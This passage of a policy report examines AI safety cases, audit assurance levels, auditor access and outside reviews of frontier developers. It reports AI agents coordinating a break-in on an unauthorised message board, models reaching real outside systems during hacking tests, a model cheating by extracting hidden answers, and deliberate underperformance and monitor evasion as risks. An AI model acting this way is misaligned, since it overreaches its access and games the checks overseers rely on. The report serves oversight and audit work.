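Someone writing a safety case knows from the start what conclusion it should reach. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance. For example, a developer's staff could pick puzzles that the model happens to be bad at, which Goemans and colleagues themselves list as a defeater. Feakins and colleagues discuss a more general criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

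Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They concede that a bad one becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company already wanted to do. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't show that a company in a hurry to release a model would use it properly.

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true. This exposes hidden assumptions. For example, to get from "the model failed the puzzles" to "the model cannot help attack a power company", the author has to add the claim that any model able to help with such an attack could also solve the puzzles. A reviewer can then challenge that claim.

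Reviewers can attach a defeater, a reason to doubt the argument, to any part of the case. Before the case is finished, the author must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk, and the record stays in the file for later reviewers. The author must also ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. A weak model would be expected to get a low puzzle score, but so would a strong model tested by evaluators who made little effort, so the score alone is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

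Someone other than the developer can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. Feakins and colleagues are wary of a similar idea, the "risk case", because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. But the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case. A counter-case from an independent team, read alongside the developer's safety case, seems more useful, particularly if the team gets the same confidential evidence as the developer.

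Independent review matters more for AI than for aircraft because an AI developer often both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. An aircraft maker also writes its own case, but an aviation authority decides whether the aircraft may fly.

### Cases that begin too late

Feakins and colleagues also criticize most AI safety cases for starting only when the model is finished. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed the final tests. An AI developer could similarly record why it left certain material out of the training data, or what it did when an early version behaved badly. The misuse case includes almost none of this.

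Bloomfield and Rushby would go further and change the system around the model. They say red teaming and other tests that treat a model as a black box "deliver very low confidence", far below what critical systems need. They recommend adding a guard, a simpler component that checks or limits what the AI does and that engineers can show to be reliable. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues for aiming at "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

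Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its computers is close to a simple guard, since it should work regardless of the model's reasoning. A classifier is less satisfactory because it is also a learned model. A simple guard is also hard to imagine for a chatbot that answers biology questions, because the danger lies in what the words mean.

### Who writes safety cases now

Bengio and colleagues report that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025. A framework describes the tests and protections a company intends to use, but it isn't an argument that a particular model is safe. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks, and that AISI started a research programme on them in 2024. Much of the published work on safety cases is still sketches and templates for imaginary systems.

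Anthropic's risk reports come closest to full safety cases for real models. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) examined the ways the model might sabotage the company or a government from within. For each, it stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent values and the company's monitoring. Evidence from similar models was strongly reassuring about plots requiring long, reliable and secret work, but less so about a single harmful act. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", and published the report with an internal review and one by METR.

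At that time, the company's policy required an "affirmative case" about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) once models passed a certain level of ability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports that cover all its deployed models. These evaluate how large the risk is, whereas a traditional safety case argues that it is acceptable. The reports still resemble safety cases in structure. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, has numbered claims with supporting sections. One claim is that the model couldn't have undermined the tests of its own behaviour, which the other claims rely on as evidence.

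Small differences in wording can matter a lot in these documents. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected a passage about its monitoring system to clarify that testers had attacked one key component, not the whole system. Readers of the first version could have mistaken the result for evidence about the whole system.

The 186-page August 2026 report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is. Much of its argument depends on the claim that the models probably can't misbehave seriously without Anthropic noticing. Several later claims treat the lack of observed plots as evidence that there are none, so they would lose much of their support if the models were better at hiding than Anthropic believes. Anthropic acknowledges that it is inherently hard to detect when a model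 deliberately does poor work.

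## Levels of assurance, auditor access and expiry of conclusions

Anthropic published its 2025 report on sabotage risk together with a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A reader who can't see the evidence behind such a review needs to know how closely the reviewers looked and whether their conclusion still applies to the models in use today.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how closely an auditor has examined a company. They count METR's review among the first audits at the lowest level. A level indicates how sure the auditor is of the findings, so an auditor could in principle report with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

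### The four levels

Each level includes the access that the levels below it provide. The example conclusions are paraphrases.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
| Access to systems | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off | Partial view inside the main systems; samples of training and testing logs | Full view inside all models; training data; detailed records of computing use | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure |
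| Access to the organisation | Written statements, organisation chart, key staff | Safety cases, records of decisions, past incidents, staff in several departments | Any process, decision or relevant employee; internal messages about safety | Full access for several separately chosen teams; short-notice inspections |
| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, including taking sample chips apart; rewards for whistleblowers |
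| Can detect | Abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Departures from documented practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Entirely new evasion techniques |
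| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API testing gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | The auditors can see all major training runs, and computing records rule out undisclosed ones above an agreed size | Hardware and cryptographic records confirm that the company kept to agreed training limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

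Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year.

### From the company's word to direct evidence

Suppose a company says it tested the final version of its model for dangerous abilities and released it only because the scores were below its limit. An AAL-1 auditor reads the company's test report, asks the head of safety how the company decided to release the model, and runs some tests through the API. If the company tested an earlier version by mistake, its documents may not show this, and the auditor would probably accept them.

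An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and compares the scores. They read the release checklist and the log of staff objections, and interview people outside the safety team about how the company made the release decision in practice. They also compare statistical patterns in the outputs of the audited and deployed models to check that customers get the model the auditor examined. A mistake about model versions would probably show up in at least one of these checks.

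Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels in financial auditing. They concede that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some other professions' standards. AAL-1 is therefore a weak basis for a high-stakes decision, although it's better than self-assessment alone.

At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them. Someone could therefore hide a dangerous model by keeping it out of the logs the auditor samples.

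### Looking for deception

Honest mistakes usually leave traces because nobody is trying to remove them. An auditor looking for fraud also has to find out what the company omitted, which is much harder than checking whether a document is accurate.

One answer is compute accounting, which compares the company's records of its computing with what its hardware could have done. As an invented example, suppose a company has 50,000 AI chips, which can supply 50,000 × 720 = 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the auditor can match 95% of that to known work or known idle time, 1.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A secret training run that needs 3 million chip-hours wouldn't fit within one month's unexplained hours, but it would fit within the 3.6 million that accumulate over two months. The auditor therefore has to shrink the unexplained share or find another way to detect a long,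 slow run.

The calculation also fails if the company has chips the auditor doesn't know about, or has tampered with the software that records their use. AAL-3 auditors assume that this monitoring works, but AAL-4 auditors don't, so they visit data centres without warning, test the hardware itself and pay whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this last level partly from arms control. They think governments such as those of the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

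### Judging a company by one of its parts

Even when the company is honest and the auditor is careful, an audit can mislead readers who treat a finding about one part as settling the risk of the whole. This mistake is called an abstraction error. For example, an auditor who tested only OpenAI's public chatbot in June 2026 could have written an accurate and favourable report. A month later, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face. The report would have been right about the chatbot, but readers who took it as an assessment of the whole company would have badly misjudged the risk.

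Brundage and colleagues call this version of the error "portfolio blindness". A developer has many models at once, including unfinished versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The public product is the easiest to audit, and it may also behave better than the others.

Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack in one conversation but help with all the steps when a user spreads them over several. Assessing parts separately can overstate risk too, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

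Few audits will cover a whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, so the audit report should at least list what the auditor left out. Readers can then tell, for example, when "the system" means only one chatbot.

### What the auditor can see

Auditors distinguish three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to alternative words. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer).

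A lot of useful evidence lies outside the model, so auditors may need training data, incident reports and meeting minutes. They may also need a version of the model that never refuses, to see what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed. Interviews help auditors judge the documents, because staff can explain who wrote a risk assessment and under what pressure.

If a company withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes another rating system, in which inadequate access at any stage of an AI system's life gives the whole AI system the lowest of four ratings. This penalizes secrecy, but a company that gives inadequate access at only one stage gets the same rating as one that shows the auditor nothing.

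Companies resist giving auditors deep access, so it is important to know how much that access helps. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying the networks' size, the information available to them and the number of queries they could make.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditors. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference in the model's outputs.

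In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final predictions did no better than chance, however many questions they asked. Each deeper kind of access helped, except access to the network's middle layer.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer. Access to more layers barely improved the score.

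These results support the idea that detecting deception takes deeper access. They also suggest that full white-box access is sometimes unnecessary, which could make negotiations easier. But the models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs. The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor with access to every layer could still miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

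### Protecting the company's secrets

Giving an outside auditor login details for a model's internals adds one more person from whom a spy could steal them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should therefore work inside the company's offices, with access much like an employee's. The company can then provide their computers, restrict them to the systems they need and check their notes before they leave.

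Other fields already restrict reviewers' access and later employment. In American patent cases, the opposing side's experts may have to read source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office, where they can't take copies and someone logs each inspection. Senior bank examiners in the United States can't take paid work from certain banks for a year after supervising them. A similar rule could stop an AI auditor from going to work for a competitor straight after an audit and taking what they had learned with them.

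A company can also divide its secrets among several auditors so that none of them sees everything. Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried using secure hardware to hide the model from the tester and the tests from the developer, but so far only on small systems that no customer relies on.

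Hiding the tests matters because a company that sees the auditor's questions could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce that text, the auditor has evidence that the company trained it on the questions.

Confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer remove sensitive details from a public report, but the auditor would control the text and state whether the missing passages matter to the conclusion. This seems a reasonable compromise, since readers would at least know when to be suspicious of a redaction.

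### How older schemes handle change

A certificate applies to one version of a product, but makers keep changing their products. Under the Common Criteria, a maker that changes a certified product can write an impact analysis, which explains each change and its effect on security. If the national authority agrees that the changes are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. After a major change, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, though it can reuse earlier results. Extending a certificate doesn't involve a new search for weaknesses, so the new version may be exposed to attacks discovered since the laboratory's evaluation. For this reason, certificates normally expire after five years even if the product hasn't changed.

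FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules, has a similar system. If a vendor changes only a limited part of a module's security features, traditionally less than 30%, a laboratory can test those changes and run a standard set of regression tests. Larger changes require a full validation.

Under such strict rules, the maker of a validated module can often fix a flaw in days, but the fixed version isn't validated until the paperwork is done. A government agency may therefore have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. AI developers would constantly face a similar choice if every change to a filter invalidated an audit, and some might delay fixing a jailbreak to keep a favourable report.

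FedRAMP, the American cloud approval scheme, has tried to move away from periodic paperwork. Traditionally, a cloud company writes a security plan that can run to hundreds of pages, sends in monthly lists of vulnerabilities, and has an assessor examine some of its controls each year. FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces much of this text with Key Security Indicators. These are short statements of what must be true, for example that every user logs in with a method that resists phishing.

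Companies write software that checks their systems against the indicators and publishes the results in machine-readable form. In the pilot for moderately sensitive services, the rules require automatic checks at least every three days. Outside assessors examine whether the checks measure the right thing, which is a better use of their time than collecting screenshots. Companies must report the largest changes in advance but may report smaller ones afterwards.

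*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) applies the same idea to AI through a scale for rating assurance frameworks. Checklists and PDF forms rate as level 1, and level 4 requires continuous evidence and automated verification.

Automated checks suit some AI controls better than others. A program can confirm every few minutes that a classifier is running, and this could have shortened the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifier. But it can't establish whether a skilled person could get past the classifier with a new trick. Automated evidence can also give false reassurance if the company that writes the check has misunderstood the control.

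### When an AI audit should lapse

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguard settings. When a condition changes, the conclusion would be downgraded or flagged until someone reviews it. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it happened, and monitor the deployed system continuously.

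Suppose an auditor signs a report on 1 September 2026 with two findings about a developer. The first is that skilled testers found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 400 hours. This finding holds for model 5.1 with version 3 of the classifier, a particular set of standing instructions and no web access. The second is that two people had approved every sampled access to the model weights between March and August. This finding holds as long as all copies of the weights stay in the storage system the auditor examined and its approval settings don't change.

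On 6 October the developer replaces model 5.1 with 5.2, which it has trained further to follow instructions more closely.

| Date | Event | Jailbreak finding | Weights finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Auditor signs the report | Valid | Valid |
| 6 October | Model 5.2 replaces 5.1 | Lapses | Stands |
| 9 October | The closest failed attacks fail again on 5.2 | Partly restored, for known attacks only | Stands |
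| 30 October | Testers finish a new 400-hour test without success | Valid for 5.2 | Stands |
| 12 November | Developer copies the weights to a second cloud provider | Stands, if that provider runs the same safeguards | Lapses |

The jailbreak finding lapses on 6 October because an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model's own refusals. The classifier is the same, but a model that follows instructions more closely may refuse less. Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether 5.2 is safe. The finding still holds for 5.1, which would matter if some customers still used that version.

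The finding about the weights still holds because the developer put the new weights in the same storage system, under the same two-person rule. The auditor should check this, and an automatic comparison of the settings can confirm it the same day. The finding still weakens with time, because the sample of approvals ended in August and unchanged settings don't prove that the second person looks at a request before approving it.

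The three-day check in October resembles the partial retest under FIPS 140. It lets the auditor report a result quickly, but it covers only attacks that somebody has already tried, so it would miss a jailbreak that works only on 5.2.

In practice, it is hard to decide which changes should invalidate an audit's findings. Developers adjust standing instructions and filters all the time, and an audit that lapsed after each adjustment would almost never be valid. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. An auditor could rerun a short test after every change and cancel the finding only if the results changed, but a short test can miss a rare failure. It seems sensible to base the threshold on the harm a change could cause, so that any loosening of a biological weapons filter triggers a review but a change in the chatbot's tone doesn't.

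The auditor also needs to know when something has changed. Companies can report changes, which works at AAL-1 and AAL-2 if they are honest and well organised. Researchers are developing "fingerprints" that use a model's answers to detect whether someone has altered its weights. They have done little work on whether outsiders could reliably detect a new filter or new standing instructions.

### The readiness forecasts

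Brundage and colleagues predicted that auditors could work at AAL-2 by early to mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They gave dates of "possibly early 2027" for AAL-3 and possibly late 2027 for AAL-4, both if significant investment began soon.

The AAL-2 forecast looks too optimistic. METR's review inside Anthropic in March 2026 involved one person for three weeks and covered only some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but couldn't query the main model involved. (The next section covers what they found.) Both reviews had some access beyond AAL-1, but neither came close to the months of work across a whole company that AAL-2 requires. No company appears to have had a full AAL-2 audit, though this doesn't prove the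 forecast wrong, because it was about what auditors could do by the middle of the year.

Companies have become more willing to let auditors in. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting outside evaluators with employee-like access, and that Anthropic's commitment is to an ongoing arrangement. An ongoing arrangement would provide some of the continuity that AAL-3 requires. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

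An AAL-3 auditor would also need full access to every model, reliable records of all major computing use and the authority to examine anything. As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded review that had tested even the security controls on a developer's internal agents. An AAL-3 pilot might begin in early 2027, but an audit at that level is very unlikely to be finished by then.

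### Criticisms of the scheme

The scheme's biggest weakness is that it uses a single number for duration, depth of access and breadth. All three rise together from AAL-1 to AAL-4, but real reviews don't follow that pattern. METR's work at Anthropic was deep, narrow and short, so it's unclear whether to call it AAL-1 or a small piece of AAL-2. The results from Goyal and colleagues support this criticism, since an auditor checking for discrimination needs to ask more questions, while one checking for deception needs a better view inside the model. It would help to report the level separately for each finding and to state the access and the hours worked.

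The boundaries between levels are also imprecise. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 access as black-box, but they include the model's written reasoning, which they define elsewhere as gray-box. A company and its auditor could exploit such inconsistencies to claim a higher level than they earned. Customers may mistake a high level for a high safety rating, as buyers have long done with Common Criteria levels.

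The cost estimates may be too low. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis alone during their short investigation at OpenAI. That case was unusual and involved a huge volume of records, but the sum is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. If AAL-3 means reading such records year-round, several million dollars may not be enough.

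Some of the people behind the scheme could gain from its adoption. The lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, according to Fortune (2026), and two of that company's staff co-wrote the paper. Insurers need audits to price risk. Brundage told Fortune that AVERI is a think tank and isn't trying to sign up large companies as customers, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

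*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of AAL-2 and above as the broadest in the literature, but points out that nobody has proposed auditing how well a company's staff understand their own systems. This gap matters more as AI models do more of the research. An engineer can approve a model-written change to a monitoring system, and give an auditor an honest and confident account of it, without understanding what it does. An auditor could test for this by asking the engineer to predict how the monitor will respond to a new case, and then running the case.

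## What outside reviews of AI developers have found

Much of the published evidence on outside reviews of frontier developers comes from METR, and most of METR's reviews concern Anthropic. The evidence is therefore narrow, but it covers more than a year and includes several reviews of the same company's arguments.

### Agreeing with Anthropic for a different reason

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives misalignment a "low" rating based on eight main claims. They include that the models are unlikely to do serious harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned only in some situations.

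Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not their alignment training or the safeguards around them. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

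This is like an auditor agreeing that a bank's vault is low-risk because there isn't much money in it. The conclusion may be right, but it is little evidence that the locks work, and it no longer holds once the bank takes in more money. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its models' capabilities might change suddenly as the models get bigger.

METR described the review as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write up and had no logs to check it against.

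For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read unredacted drafts and internal materials, sent written questions and interviewed employees. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. But METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it conceded that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review.

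In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how much a model's ability to recognise a test weakens the evidence from alignment tests. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version.

The October 2026 criticism goes further, since it applies to most of the argument that the models behave well. METR may have become stricter, or the evidence may have become less convincing as the models improved. METR reviewed different models with different access each time, so comparing the reviews can't show which explanation is right.

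### How fast AI speeds up research

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. The worry is that AI models will do so much of the work of building better models that progress becomes too fast for safety checks to keep up. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the catastrophic risk from this "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

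That isn't the same as finding that the risk was high, and it takes much less access than estimating the risk independently.

In November METR reviewed the same section of the August report, this time with extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

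The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also expressed different levels of certainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

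The public statement was consistent with those figures but left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was about it, omissions that only someone with both versions could have noticed.

### Testing other people's models

METR also tests models before their release, usually with much less access to the company. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model did well enough that METR couldn't put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

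Later that month, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. A single score would have hidden this problem, so METR's description of the cheating is probably more useful than the measurement.

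In the summer of 2025, competitors OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with serious misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3.

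A competitor has the expertise to find faults and little reason to overlook them, but it also gains if the other company looks bad. It may have designed its tests around weaknesses it has already fixed in its own models. The exercise tested only the models, so it provided no evidence about how either company protected its weights or decided what to release.

Government institutes have sometimes had better access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security vulnerabilities. An attacker could have combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the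 problem within one business day.

Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models that didn't refuse requests, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

A working attack is hard to dispute, but fixing it doesn't show that the remaining safeguards were adequate. AISI does not declare any system safe. OpenAI wrote this account of the work.

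A government can also test a model without its developer's help if the weights are public. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI tested the downloadable models, so the results don't cover any filters DeepSeek uses in its own service. The US government has an interest in American models doing well, but other researchers can download the same weights and check the results.

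Outside tests can do harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

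AISI reported the incident in August and published its investigation in October, alongside Anthropic's. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in such tests. The result helps show how the model behaves without those safeguards. It also shows that a testing body needs its own containment controls, and that someone should check them.

### Investigations inside the companies

Incidents have also led companies to let reviewers look at their internal records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

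OpenAI had planned a two-day on-site visit for the investigators, but invited them back twice because the data had gaps. It had blocked access to the main model, even for its own employees, so the investigators could be more certain about what the agents did and wrote than about why they did it or whether the same model would do it again.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate three-week exercise with deep access that found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models, and says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. METR had not evaluated the claim about patching, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws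 in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

Preparing for a review can reveal a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was then assembling transcripts for METR when it discovered some that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

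Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. METR had not yet analysed anything when the fourth incident came to light. Anthropic rechecked which records it had because it had to hand over a complete set.

### What reviewers could see and publish

A reader needs to know what material each review was based on and how far the company controlled the published text.

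| Review | What METR could use | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal materials, written answers, staff interviews | Anthropic redacted parts of the report under review |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model through an API, its raw reasoning, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
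| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's misalignment review. That looks alarming, but METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions while Anthropic checked the text. METR made minor wording changes and improved some of its methodology after feedback. The strongest reason to believe that Anthropic didn't soften the review is how critical the review is.

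The last review in the table had the deepest access, but it is also the one readers can check least. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on hidden evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence as well as its honesty.

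Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. Those details are also commercially valuable, and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons.

Some reviews with deep access are less heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

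Anthropic has given outside reviewers more access since the misalignment review began. The company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. This arrangement should let METR check more of the company's claims directly, but six people can't examine everything. None of the published reviews had the access needed to rule out deliberate concealment.

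### Grading safety frameworks

Most companies have had much less outside scrutiny than Anthropic and OpenAI, but anyone can read their published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve of these in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They took 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them into identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They gave each framework a percentage for how fully its text met each criterion, and combined these percentages into an overall score.

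Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot just by copying one another.

Assurance processes were the weakest area. These include the methods a company plans to use to show that a model is safe despite its dangerous capabilities, the assumptions those methods depend on, and the company's evidence that the methods are good enough. The best company scored 30%, and nine of the twelve scored 10% or less.

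The study graded only companies' documents, so a company that ignored its own excellent framework would score well, while one that followed careful but unwritten procedures would score badly. Some criteria are also open to dispute, such as the one that marked companies down for not setting numerical limits on acceptable risk. The scores are now a year old, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its score applies to an earlier version.

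Still, the low scores for assurance fit what METR found in Anthropic's risk report ten months later. A company can manage without a good method for showing that its models are aligned while they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Few of the frameworks explained what the company would do once its models could cause one.

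## Auditor independence, competence and accreditation

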